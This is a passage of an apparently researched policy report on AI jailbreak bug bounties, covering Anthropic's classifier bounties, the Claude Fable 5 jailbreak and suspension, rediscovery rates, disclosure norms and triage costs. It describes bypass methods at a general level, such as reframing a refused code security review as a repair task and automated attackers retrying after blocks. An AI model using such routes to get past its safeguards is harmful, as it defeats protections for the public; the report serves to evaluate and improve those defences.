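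The result is more convincing if participants found smaller flaws in the same round, because this suggests that they were trying and that the graders could recognise a success. The faulty installation in Anthropic's first bounty provided a similar check, because it was a real hole in the defences and a participant found it, although only one of the 113 reports exposed it. A lab could run this check deliberately by planting a known weakness and timing how long participants take to find it.

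### Fable 5 before and after release

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, published in June, describes two bounties for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Anthropic ran both with Gray Swan, separately from the HackerOne channel it opened in July. In the public bounty, people attacked Claude Opus 4.8 protected by safeguards similar to Fable 5's. They made about 100,000 attempts over roughly 1,000 hours of work and found no universal jailbreak, but they did find two narrow ones, both for simpler tasks that also have legitimate uses. In the private bounty, people attacked Fable 5 itself, and none of their 2,000 submissions succeeded.

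Anthropic then turned the private bounty into hourly paid work, partly to keep people engaged. Under a bounty, participants expect to earn less as a model gets harder to break and may leave, so a failure to break the model may partly reflect a lack of effort.

Anthropic lists other limits on these results. Participants couldn't automate attacks through its API or return to an earlier point in a conversation after being blocked. In the private bounty, vetting and a short schedule also reduced the number of attempts.

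Testers outside the bounties got further:

- The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, needed only a few hours to find a jailbreak that got answers to single questions about offensive hacking. In about two more days it extended this to some attacks with several steps, but it couldn't yet get the model to complete long tasks reliably.
- Trajectory Labs, a testing company, got Opus 4.8 with safeguards like Fable 5's to exploit a vulnerability in the Firefox browser. It had developed the method against an earlier version of the safeguards and spent five days adapting it.
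- Anthropic built an automated attacker that could go back and retry after a block. It completed 5% of a set of short hacking tasks on Fable 5, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8 with that model's usual safeguards.

None of these testers found a universal jailbreak, and two other companies failed to complete any of the tasks they attempted. But the bounty results alone made Fable 5's safeguards look stronger than they were.

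The fall from 57% to 5% is better evidence of progress than a comparison between bounty rounds, because the same attacker tried the same tasks on both models. It may still overstate the progress, because Anthropic trained the classifiers partly on attacks from its own automated red-teamers, and the classifiers may be unusually good at blocking such attacks.

The US government acted on the Amazon researchers' bypass three days after Fable 5's release. If the bypass was as minor as Anthropic says, the bounties may have missed it because they tested for other things. Participants had to complete a fixed set of offensive tasks, such as writing ransomware, and a method that helps only with routine defensive work might not have completed any of them. The bypass still contributed to the model's suspension, so a bounty can give an accurate result about the harm it tests for and miss a problem that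 leads to a crisis for the lab.

The most useful outside comparison comes from 0DIN, the Mozilla programme that buys jailbreaks. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports that 130 jailbreaks already known to 0DIN worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. 0DIN has an interest in showing that jailbreaks still work, which makes the downward trend more believable. But the suspension cut its testing of Fable 5 short, so the last figure is a minimum. Results on old jailbreaks are also weak evidence of how well a model resists new ones, and the figures don't separate the effect of bounties from that of Anthropic's other work.

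In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Fable 5.1, reported no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak. This is a weaker claim than saying that nobody has found a universal jailbreak. Critical is the highest of five levels on Anthropic's draft scale, so serious jailbreaks could exist at the level below. The scale also gives a jailbreak no points for discoverability if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, so one reported through a secret bounty could receive a lower rating than the same jailbreak posted online. That makes sense for judging immediate danger, but it makes the rating a poor measure of how hard the model is to break.

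### OpenAI's missing results

OpenAI's bounties could provide an independent check, but its announcements give the terms and not the results. OpenAI (2025) kept the findings of its first biology round confidential, as it did in later rounds. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) opened the next round without reporting the first round's results. When OpenAI doubled the reward in July 2026, it didn't say whether anyone had won the earlier prizes.

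OpenAI might have raised the reward because nobody had succeeded and it wanted people to try harder, or because someone had succeeded and the report had proved valuable. The company may have learned a lot from these rounds, but outsiders can't use them to judge whether its models have become harder to break.

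## Do bounties prevent exploits from being published or used?

Buying a jailbreak can prevent harm in two ways. If the finder would otherwise have published, sold or used it, the payment may keep it private. If somebody else would have found and misused it, the payment helps only if the lab fixes the weakness first. If neither would have happened, the lab still learns something about its safeguards but doesn't prevent any misuse.

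Let $q$ be the chance that, without the bounty, the finder would have released or misused the jailbreak. Let $r$ be the chance that someone else would find it and do the same, and $f$ the chance that the lab's fix arrives before that person does. If the three are independent and the bounty keeps the finder quiet, the chance that the purchase prevents harm is

$$q(1-r) + rf$$

The first term covers cases where the finder was the only threat, and the second covers those where someone else was a threat but the fix came in time. With made-up values of 5% for $q$, 10% for $r$ and 80% for $f$, the purchase has a 12.5% chance of preventing harm, and 8 of those 12.5 percentage points come from the fix.

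In private programmes, $q$ is probably small. Labs vet the participants, and people who will sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) probably would not have posted a jailbreak online. Some of them would never have looked for one without the prize. These bounties therefore probably prevent harm mainly by protecting against rediscovery, in which a second party independently finds the same flaw.

### How often do people rediscover software flaws?

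Security researchers have argued about rediscovery since at least 2005, when Eric Rescorla and Andy Ozment published opposing papers on it. Governments care how often it happens because they sometimes keep software flaws secret to use them for spying. If other people rarely find the same flaws, this secrecy does little harm.

In 2017, the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published estimates about zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. RAND estimated that other people find only around 6% of them within a year, according to The Hill's *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought*. The security company Sophos reports that RAND put their average life at 6.9 years, although a quarter didn't last 1.51 years.

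In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) found a higher rate of 12.7% across their whole dataset, with 10.8% for Chrome and 21.9% for Android. Earlier estimates ranged from 1% to 9%. The first version of their paper, which The Hill covered, gave 15% to 20% within a year, but they revised it three months later.

Part of the gap between the two groups' rates may come from the flaws they studied. RAND looked at flaws that had stayed secret, while Herr and colleagues looked at disclosed ones. Flaws that are easy to find are less likely to stay secret for years, so RAND's sample probably contained harder ones. Neither rate is the chance of misuse, because the second finder may be another honest researcher.

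A low rediscovery rate is also hard to interpret. *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure* (Ablon, Herr and colleagues, 2017) gives two possible explanations. Flaws may be hard to find, or there may be so many that two people rarely find the same one. In the second case, fixing one flaw gives only modest protection, because an attacker can find another. Both explanations support keeping flaws secret, but even a small chance of rediscovery may make secrecy too risky.

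Buying a jailbreak prevents less harm if jailbreaks are abundant, because an attacker can switch to another one. The formula above counts the purchase as preventing harm even when the attacker switches, so it overstates the benefit.

The lab also has to fix the exploit quickly. In Chrome and Android, Herr and colleagues found that more than 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the first disclosure. If the same is true of jailbreaks, a lab that takes a month to fix one will be too late to stop most of the people who rediscover it.

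### Do people rediscover jailbreaks more often?

Other users will probably find a simple jailbreak independently. Finding a flaw in a browser usually takes some technical skill, but anyone can type a request into a chatbot. A popular model receives requests from millions of people, and some of those requests will get past a safeguard by accident. The Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards by asking for help with an ordinary programming task, so other users would almost certainly have found the same bypass within days.

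It is less clear whether bounties prevent people from publishing or using universal jailbreaks, which are what bounties mostly pay for. The four that Anthropic's paid testers found in its older classifiers took 27 hours each on average, and few people will spend that long on something that might get their account banned. But attackers can build on techniques that are already public. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, report that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple public techniques. Rich Barton-Cooper manages research at MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several labs.

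Suppose a model has 200 universal jailbreaks, all equally easy to find. If an attacker finds one, there is a 1 in 200 chance that it is the one the lab has just bought. The rediscovery rate for that jailbreak would be tiny, yet the model would be easy to break, and blocking one prompt would barely help. But if the 200 jailbreaks came from four vulnerability patterns, with 50 in each, a fix that blocked a whole pattern would remove a quarter of them.

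Anthropic's experience looks more like the second case. Many attacks on its original classifiers followed the same two patterns, which suggests that people rediscover patterns far more often than exact prompts. If so, a bounty prevents much more misuse when the lab blocks the whole pattern behind a report rather than only the reported prompt. Labs could check this by publishing how many reports repeat an earlier prompt and how many repeat only its pattern.

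Rediscovery probably also clusters around a model's release, when many people start testing it at once. Within three days of Fable 5's launch, Amazon's researchers, a well-known hacker and the bounty company 0DIN had all attacked it. The jailbreaks Hall reports were already in 0DIN's catalogue, so anyone with a similar list could have used them without discovering anything new. A bounty that opens after launch will miss much of this early activity.

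### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. It released Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to a small group of trusted organisations. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) quotes a source close to Anthropic as saying that the company had told the government about the planned release several times and that officials had not objected.

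That week, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable 5's safeguards. Katie Moussouris, a bug bounty pioneer who had received Amazon's report from Anthropic, gives the most detailed public account of the tests in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers used some code with publicly known flaws and some with new flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but would repair it. The researchers then turned its output into test scripts through several manual steps.

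Moussouris considers this ordinary defensive work, not a bypass. Kahn (2026) points out in *‘Fix this code’* that an attacker could still use the process, because a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it.

On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that they encouraged him to take it to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and that he did so the same day. Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of other labs' leading models. Axios reports that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

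There are conflicting accounts of what happened on Friday, June 12. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said that the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and didn't explain the threat.

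The order imposing export controls arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. The order barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had cut off everyone.

Officials seem to have objected to Anthropic's reaction as well as to the jailbreak. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the shutdown would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing the finding as isolated. Anthropic held that weaker models could do the same things. Kahn reports that about 100 security professionals made a similar argument in an open letter.

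Anthropic sent senior engineers to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday the talks had stalled. A US official later said that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency had judged Anthropic's first changes inadequate, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). Anthropic, however, says the Center's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Both accounts could be true, since safeguards can be strong overall and still let through the one technique that officials wanted to stop.

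Anthropic then trained the new classifier to block that technique. The classifier also raised more false alarms, roughly as Moussouris had predicted when she wrote that any attempt to fix the behaviour would only weaken the model for defenders. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access on July 1.

### Did Anthropic know before the government?

Anthropic probably heard about the jailbreak shortly before officials did. Herrera and Nolan write that Amazon "promptly notified Anthropic" and place this before Jassy's calls on June 11, but they don't give a date. Three days before their article, Kahn wrote that it was unclear when Amazon first contacted Anthropic. Moussouris's account suggests that Anthropic had the report before the export controls, which she says nobody expected, but doesn't establish that Anthropic had it before Jassy spoke to officials.

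If Amazon did all its testing after the public release, Anthropic had about two days' notice at most. Software companies traditionally got a few months to fix a flaw before the finder published it. Amazon may also have had a separate reason to tell the government. Nolan cites a Politico report, based on an unnamed source, that officials had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

The case shows how much a disputed jailbreak can hurt a lab, since Anthropic lost its two newest models for 19 days while it was preparing to list its shares. But it is poor evidence that a bounty would have helped. Amazon had at least $13 billion invested in Anthropic and apparently reported the problem without any reward, so a $35,000 prize would hardly have changed its behaviour. The jailbreak was also narrow and unrelated to biology, so Anthropic's standing offer didn't cover it.

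A bounty participant might have found the same technique before launch, but Anthropic would probably have judged it minor and left it unfixed, since it held that view even after the government complained. An NDA might have prevented the suspension, but only by keeping the finding from officials. An agreed way of judging severity would probably have helped more, and Anthropic began drafting one with other companies after the episode.

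### Why do researchers publish jailbreaks?

The best-known public attack on Fable 5 came from a hacker called Pliny the Liberator. Shortly after the launch, Pliny claimed on X to have "liberated" the model and posted screenshots of answers on subjects including chemistry, explosives and hacking. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that Fable 5 hadn't produced some of these answers and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. It said that Pliny had exploited a long-standing weakness of language models by coaxing Fable 5 past its own refusals, but had not got past the separate classifiers that guard against the worst risks.

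If Anthropic is right, Pliny's finding would have earned nothing from a bounty for universal jailbreaks. It got so much attention on X that Hall blamed it for the export controls, although Anthropic and the reporters who covered the events trace the controls to Amazon's report. People can get publicity even for a jailbreak that a lab considers worthless, and a bounty limited to universal jailbreaks offers them no payment for reporting it instead. This limitation matters less because the jailbreaks that bounties reject should usually be the less dangerous ones to publish.

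Researchers with serious findings have other reasons to avoid private programmes. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that, because of the NDAs, researchers must choose between keeping their work secret indefinitely and publishing it on X, as many do. Researchers build careers on published work, so secrecy can harm them more than the prize helps. Commenters on the forum Hacker News were largely critical of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 biology bounty. One said the work very much matched their interests but that an NDA was a lot to ask.

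Participants also can't be sure of being paid for a good report. Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that the labs grade reports themselves, often against rubrics participants can't see. They add that labs have a reason to play down the findings, because labs like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing. A participant whose report is rejected still can't publish it. Moussouris, whom they quote, asks why anyone would sign an NDA to tell an organisation about its flaws when it may not pay.

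Both people making these complaints have a stake in the matter, since they have reported jailbreaks to labs and want more freedom to talk about them. Hacker News comments are also weak evidence of how many skilled people stay away. OpenAI or Anthropic could help settle this by publishing how many accepted applicants decline to sign.

Researchers who report a jailbreak outside a bounty program may get no substantive reply. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI's safety address about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that it had produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. He and Gleave also tried Google's in-product reporting tools and found no way to describe the method that had produced a bad answer. They suggest that labs may fear creating a record that a plaintiff could later use to show negligence. This is possible, but neglect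 or a badly run inbox could also explain the lack of response.

A researcher who gets no reply from a lab can still sell the jailbreak to a legitimate buyer such as 0DIN, and a less scrupulous researcher might sell it to criminals. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note Anthropic's own warning that a lack of well-paid, legitimate channels could push people towards the black market. A grievance alone can also lead a researcher to publish exploits. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite a security researcher who recently published six Microsoft vulnerabilities as a warning to companies that threaten researchers or break promises to them.

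A bounty therefore prevents the most publication when it attracts people who would otherwise publish, but the present terms seem to put off many of them. Paying more might attract some. Letting them write about their work after the lab fixes the exploit might attract more, with little downside for the lab.

### The case for secrecy before a fix

Labs have a strong reason to keep a working jailbreak secret until they have fixed it. People may need no skill to use a published prompt, and if it makes a model give out weapons instructions, the lab can't take them back. Anthropic says it wants to find major jailbreaks first, with its safety partners, and fix them before malicious people can use them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that publishing a powerful jailbreak before a fix is unsafe.

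They disagree with the labs about what should happen later. Under the older norms of software security, a finder kept quiet for a few months but could privately warn other affected companies in the meantime. This gave the company both time and a deadline to fix the flaw. An indefinite NDA removes the deadline, and if most rediscoveries happen soon after the first discovery, a late fix leaves the flaw open when others are most likely to find it.

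Keeping a flaw secret after it is fixed is also harder to justify for a chatbot than for ordinary software. Many people take weeks or months to install a software update, so attackers can keep using a published flaw long after the fix is released. But a lab can update a hosted model for everyone at once. The labs' best argument for secrecy is that an attacker might use the old technique to build a variant, or try it on another company's model.

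Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a compromise that mostly answers this reply. Researchers would keep full prompts and harmful outputs secret, but could describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. They could also report a jailbreak to governments and other affected labs.

Anthropic already allows something similar for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Its reporting channel pays nothing, but it requires no NDA and lets researchers publish once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic is more open here because of outside pressure after the suspension, not because the risks differ. They may be right about the timing, but the risks do differ in a relevant way, because defenders who learn that a model can attack a piece of software can patch it much faster than anyone can protect people against a new pathogen.

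### Have bounties reduced public jailbreaks or misuse?

Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking to get help with weapons, explosives and planning attacks, and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks too. They don't say which techniques these groups used, so it's hard to know whether a bounty could have bought them first. A private bounty at a leading lab wouldn't stop a group that relies on techniques already posted online or on a model with weak safeguards.

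There is even less evidence about Fable 5. Semafor reported that the US government suspected a Chinese-linked group of using Amazon's jailbreak before the suspension, but Semafor couldn't establish what the suspicion was based on, according to Nolan. Anthropic said that the White House had never raised Chinese access to Mythos in their talks. After Pliny's post, Anthropic reviewed recent use and told SecurityWeek that it had found no evidence of anyone getting past the safeguards to produce genuinely dangerous content. That is mildly reassuring, but the review might also miss a jailbreak that got past the classifiers.

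We can't tell from 0DIN's falling counts whether fewer jailbreaks became public after a bounty opened. The counts cover only old attacks, so they could fall even while people were publishing more new ones. Public jailbreak claims have continued, including one Pliny made 22 months after Anthropic announced its 2024 bounty.

Researchers could test the effect on OpenAI's models, because OpenAI pays for universal jailbreaks in biology but has no comparable offer for cyberattacks. They could count the serious jailbreaks that people posted each month in both areas. If those in biology fell relative to those for hacking after the bounty opened, that would be decent evidence that the bounty kept some of them private. The numbers would be small, and people might be more reluctant to post biological jailbreaks even without a bounty, so the count would need to start well before the first biology bounty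 in July 2025.

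## What does a programme cost the lab?

Staff time probably costs the lab more than the rewards, which are the easiest cost to measure. In its first classifier bounty, Anthropic paid $95,000 for an estimated 4,720 hours of attacks, or about $20 an hour, which is cheap for skilled work. That doesn't include the cost of screening applicants, running the model, checking reports or fixing weaknesses.

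### Rewards

Sharma and colleagues spent almost $3,000 of the $95,000 on surveys, paying participants $50 each time they reported their hours. Dividing the total by the estimated hours gives

$$\frac{\$95{,}000}{4{,}720 \text{ hours}} \approx \$20 \text{ per hour}$$

The price was between $13 and $29 an hour, based on the 90% interval for the hours, or higher if participants exaggerated their time. Anthropic paid about $840 for each of the 113 reports, or about $1,120 for each of the 85 it didn't exclude.

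The price was low partly because labs pay bounties only for results. Contractors working the same number of hours at $100 an hour would have cost Anthropic $472,000, including time spent on failed attacks. But contractors might have needed fewer hours, since many of the participants' queries wouldn't have counted as successful jailbreaks on any model.

The safeguards also held up well, so nobody earned the top reward of $15,000. Ten universal jailbreaks could have added $150,000 to the cost. Total payouts therefore tend to fall as safeguards improve, unless the lab raises its rates, as Anthropic and OpenAI both have. In later rounds, Anthropic also added a 5% bonus for each answer at least three-quarters as detailed as an unguarded model's, according to Cunningham and colleagues. This costs more per jailbreak but gives people a reason to keep going after they reach the pass mark.

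These sums are much smaller than what large companies pay for software flaws. Google paid a record $17.1 million in bounties in 2025, according to SecurityWeek, about 180 times the cost of Anthropic's round. But individual software rewards are often small. Quinn reports in *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty* that OpenAI's security bounty had rewarded 417 flaws, with an average reward of $590.95 over the latest three months. The first two rewards in OpenAI's public safety programme averaged $500.

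### Platform fees, screening and model access

The $95,000 is what participants received, so it doesn't include any fee to HackerOne. A fee of 20% of the rewards, for example, would have added $19,000.

Screening was wasteful in that Anthropic assessed more than four applications for each active participant, and over half of the people it invited did too little to count as active. Using Claude to grade applicants' answers reduced the cost of each application, but a lab would be unwise to let a model alone decide who gets paid to attack its weapons safeguards.

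The lab also needs experts to write the target questions. These have to test for dangerous knowledge without revealing any to the people who read them.

Free access to a leading model is worth money, so some people may apply without intending to look for flaws. Anthropic at first gave participants credits to spend on its API, the interface programmers use to reach its models. It later gave them access to a specially named version of the model that used no credits, partly to prevent misuse. When Cunningham and colleagues counted attacks, they included only participants who had more than 5% of their queries blocked, because the others might have been using the programme for something else. Someone using free access to build an ordinary app would rarely trigger a classifier designed to catch questions about weapons.

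The 5% filter is crude because a participant could trigger the classifiers with one query in fifteen, use the other fourteen for his own work, and still count as an attacker. Labs could look at what people asked as well as how often the classifiers blocked them, though this would take more staff time.

The cost of running the model is probably modest. In the test of Anthropic's production system, participants made about 198,000 attempts in an estimated 1,736 hours, or 114 an hour. If each attempt cost five cents to run, that would add about $6 to the cost of each hour of testing. Long prompts or a more expensive model could make that figure several times higher.

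### The DEF CON bounty

*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) gives the best public account of triage. It describes a two-day bounty at the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2024. The target was OLMo, an openly published language model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. The 495 participants submitted 200 reports and earned $7,400 from a $10,000 prize pool, an average of $37 a report.

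The organisers wanted more than jailbreaks, so they wrote documentation that described what OLMo was for and deliberately claimed too much, then asked participants to disprove the claims. Judges from the Allen Institute and the UL Research Institutes, a safety research organisation, considered whether each flaw was important, was supported by the evidence, and contradicted the documentation.

Most participants instead tried to get harmful answers past WildGuard, the separate model that filtered OLMo's conversations. Many submitted a single prompt that had worked once. The judges rejected these reports at first, which frustrated people used to finding software flaws, where one working example is often enough. So during the first day the judges began paying $50 for an interesting single prompt, and kept a $500 reward for evidence of a systematic failure.

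The $50 reward attracted too many jailbreaks because participants could mass-produce them. By the end of the day, the judges had stopped paying it for jailbreaks and instead offered $500 to anyone who could show that their jailbreak exposed a more general weakness.

The small rewards still did some good. One participant, a security engineer, began with single-prompt jailbreaks and was annoyed when the rules changed. After several talks with the judges, he learned to demonstrate broader failures and won two $500 rewards and a $1,000 bonus for the best body of work. He earned $2,350 in total, almost a third of all the money paid. McGregor and colleagues think he would have given up without the early $50 payments, but wouldn't have produced his best work if the judges hadn't raised the standard. They recommend that companies keep some reward for single examples but limit how much people can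 earn from it.

### Why each report needs a small peer review

McGregor and colleagues call the judging of each report a "mini-peer review", because a report is a scientific argument about how a model behaves. Suppose someone submits ten prompts that got OLMo to write insults. The judges need to know whether the submitter tried ten prompts or a thousand, whether the outputs are really insults, and whether the same approach works on other requests. They also need to know whether anyone expected the filter to stop every insult.

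The event's software made part of this easier by recording every prompt and answer, so participants couldn't hide failed attempts. Spot checks still found several reports whose conclusions didn't match their own data.

Other questions needed judgement or expertise. Some answers would be harmful if the user had bad intentions and useful otherwise. Some were illegal or taboo in one country and acceptable in another. The judges consulted legal experts, and had to work out whether a chemical formula in one answer was for a dangerous or illegal substance. McGregor and colleagues suggest that a company that can't judge reports about some use of its model should consider forbidding that use. This wouldn't solve the problem for a lab with a biology bounty, because its researchers have already forbidden the dangerous uses and still need biologists to tell when the model has helped with one.

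The judges saved time by doing the quickest checks first. They sent most reports back at the first stage because the flaw was insignificant, usually another example of a known weakness. They also in effect ran a help desk, because few participants knew what a good report looked like.

The paper doesn't give the hours worked, but they probably cost more than the rewards. If ten people worked two eight-hour days, they spent an average of 48 minutes on each report, and at $100 an hour their time would have cost $16,000. Staff from Bugcrowd, a bounty platform, and Dreadnode, a security start-up, also kept the four pieces of software running.

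Reading reports closely also had benefits. The judges discovered that they had set up WildGuard wrongly. When it detected a harmful request, it only prompted OLMo again with instructions to refuse, so OLMo could still answer. Another participant, a policy researcher, showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it false, and the Allen Institute changed the documentation to say that the model wasn't suitable for this. That change took very little work, but a similar warning wouldn't stop someone who wanted help with a weapon.

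Anthropic's bounty avoids much of this work by setting the questions in advance and using Claude to grade the answers. Cunningham and colleagues found that giving participants practice questions with grading rubrics also improved the reports. A broader programme needs people to sort more of the reports. OpenAI says its safety and security bounty teams both triage reports and may pass them between the two programmes (quoted in SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*).

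Fast triage is especially expensive. After the suspension of Fable 5, Anthropic said it was creating a team to watch its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. Keeping one person on duty at all times takes 8,760 hours a year. At $100 an hour, that is $876,000, or nine times the rewards in the first round. The team may have other duties, in which case only part of that would be a cost of the bounty.

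### The flood of AI-written reports

AI has made software flaws much easier to report, but people still have to check most of the reports. The best-documented case is curl, an open-source tool for transferring data that runs in phones, cars, televisions and many other devices. According to the website CoClaw, curl's bounty opened in April 2019 and paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, or roughly $1,150 each.

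By July 2025, when curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), only about 5% of that year's reports to the project described real vulnerabilities. CoClaw's summary of the post says that three or four members of the seven-person security team usually spent 30 minutes to three hours each on a report, or 1.5 to 12 person-hours in total. At a 5% success rate, the team would spend 30 to 240 person-hours reading 20 reports for each real vulnerability.

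According to the Linux news site LWN, Stenberg tried several filters. He added a form that asked people whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. He banned people who used AI, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming reduced the problem but didn't end it. At the end of January 2026, curl closed the bounty.

In March curl began accepting reports through HackerOne again, but did not restore the rewards. The following month Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that the junk reports had stopped. Reports were arriving at about double the 2025 rate, and 15–16% were now confirmed vulnerabilities, a slightly higher share than in 2024. Almost all the reports still showed signs of AI help. By May the project was receiving more than one report a day (*The pressure*, Stenberg, 2026).

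The money may have attracted some of the junk, but AI tools were improving at the same time, and developers of many other projects told Stenberg that they were seeing the same change. Curl's experience can't separate the two explanations.

Better reports haven't reduced the curl team's total work, either. The team wastes less time on false reports but has more real flaws to fix. In April, Stenberg thought curl might publish close to 50 vulnerabilities in 2026, whereas the bounty led to 87 in almost seven years.

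Google has struggled with the same problem despite having far more staff. In March 2026 it reported a "massive surge" of AI-generated reports to its open-source bounty (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs*). Some contained invented explanations of how an attacker could trigger a flaw, and others described real mistakes in code that no attacker could reach. Google demanded stronger proof and stopped paying for some minor flaws, but that didn't solve the problem. On October 1 it stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities, saying that the "vast majority" of automated submissions were not valid. It still accepts supply-chain reports and plans an update on the programme in early 2027 (Poireault, 2026, *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*). Its separate bounty for AI products remains open.

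Other organisations have limited who can report or how much:

- Apple capped the number of open reports after unchecked AI findings filled its queue (Ticong, 2026, *Apple Caps Bug-Bounty Reports After AI Slop Flood*).
- GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, split its bounty into a public and a private scheme (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*).
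- Nextcloud, a software company, paused its bounty in April. Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports* adds that submissions to Bugcrowd, which hosts OpenAI's public bounties, more than quadrupled in three weeks in March, and that most were false or of low quality.

Hiring more people to triage reports may not be enough. Casey Ellis, who founded Bugcrowd, estimates that both good and bad reports have increased about tenfold. Ellis (2026) argues in *Needle problem?* that triage is neither easy nor repetitive, and that companies designed their queues never to miss a real flaw. If a company insists on that standard, an expert has to spend time on every plausible false report.

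Private jailbreak bounties should have less of this problem. A lab can look up the exchange in its own records and grade the model's answer automatically, so it can quickly reject a report of an invented jailbreak. Labs also vet participants and remove those who waste time. An open channel such as OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty has less protection, especially when a report describes a subtle agent failure that staff must reproduce.

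AI-generated jailbreaks that work may be the harder problem for labs. If a model can produce hundreds of variations on one weakness, each could pass the automatic grader, and staff would still need to decide which were new. Paying once for each vulnerability pattern, as Anthropic's software bounty does for flaws with the same cause, would remove much of the incentive to submit variations, but someone would still have to identify the pattern.

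### A rough total for the first round

The table gives a very rough estimate of what Anthropic's first round cost, based on these figures and with staff time valued at $100 an hour. Only the rewards figure has been published.

| Cost | Assumption | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and surveys | Published total | $95,000 |
| Platform fee | A fifth of rewards | $19,000 |
| Screening | Ten minutes for each of 800 applications | $13,000 |
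| Model access | Five cents an attempt, at the later round's pace | $27,000 |
| Triage | 1.5 to 12 hours a report, as at curl | $17,000–$136,000 |
| Running the programme | Two people for three months | $100,000 |
| **Total** | | **$271,000–$390,000** |

On these assumptions the round cost $57 to $83 for each hour of attack, and rewards were a quarter to a third of the total. The triage estimate may be too high because Claude did much of the grading, and the estimate for running the programme could easily be wrong by a factor of two. But the full cost would be close to $20 an hour only if staff costs were very low. The table also leaves out the cost of fixing any problems found.

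### What fixes cost ordinary users

Some fixes make the model refuse more of users' requests and raise the lab's computing costs. After the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, Sharma and colleagues built a better version by giving the classifier many more examples of harmless content and adjusting the thresholds. This version refused about 1.74% when its rules covered all CBRN weapons. A version for chemical weapons alone raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

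Cunningham and colleagues compared the four later systems on real traffic.

| System | Requests refused | Computing cost, relative to separate classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two-stage system | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Production system | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The production system refuses about one request in 2,000, while the prototype refused nearly one in two. It is also over 40 times cheaper to run than the exchange classifier. If the separate classifiers added roughly 24% to the cost of running a model, as in the earlier test, the production system adds a little under 1%.

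Most of the fall in refusals came before the redesign, since even the separate classifiers refused only 0.073%. The reduction in computing came later, mainly from checking most traffic with a classifier or probe that needs little compute. So a lab can respond to new attacks without making its product slower or more annoying, at least when it has time to redesign the system.

Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% with the earlier 0.38%, which slightly exaggerates the improvement because the older figure counts conversations and the newer one counts queries. A conversation may contain several queries. The older figure also comes from a sample of only 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 conversations.

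The averages also don't show which users lose most. Sharma and colleagues found that refusals rose more noticeably on harmless chemistry questions, and Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than their other classifiers did. Someone who uses Claude to plan holidays will probably never see a refusal from these systems, but a chemistry student may see several.

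A quick fix can block more harmless requests. The classifier that Anthropic added after the Amazon report on Fable 5 does this to coding and debugging requests, though the company gives no figure for the increase. Anthropic tells the user about the block and passes the request to Claude Opus 4.8, so the user still gets an answer, but from a weaker model. Anthropic had already made the classifiers more cautious for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

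Staff who build safeguards also can't spend that time on other work. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its safeguards by moving people from other teams.

Only part of what a lab spends on classifiers is a cost of the bounty, because a lab with a dangerous model needs them whether or not it pays outsiders to attack them. The bounty adds the cost of fixing flaws that the lab would otherwise have found later or not at all.

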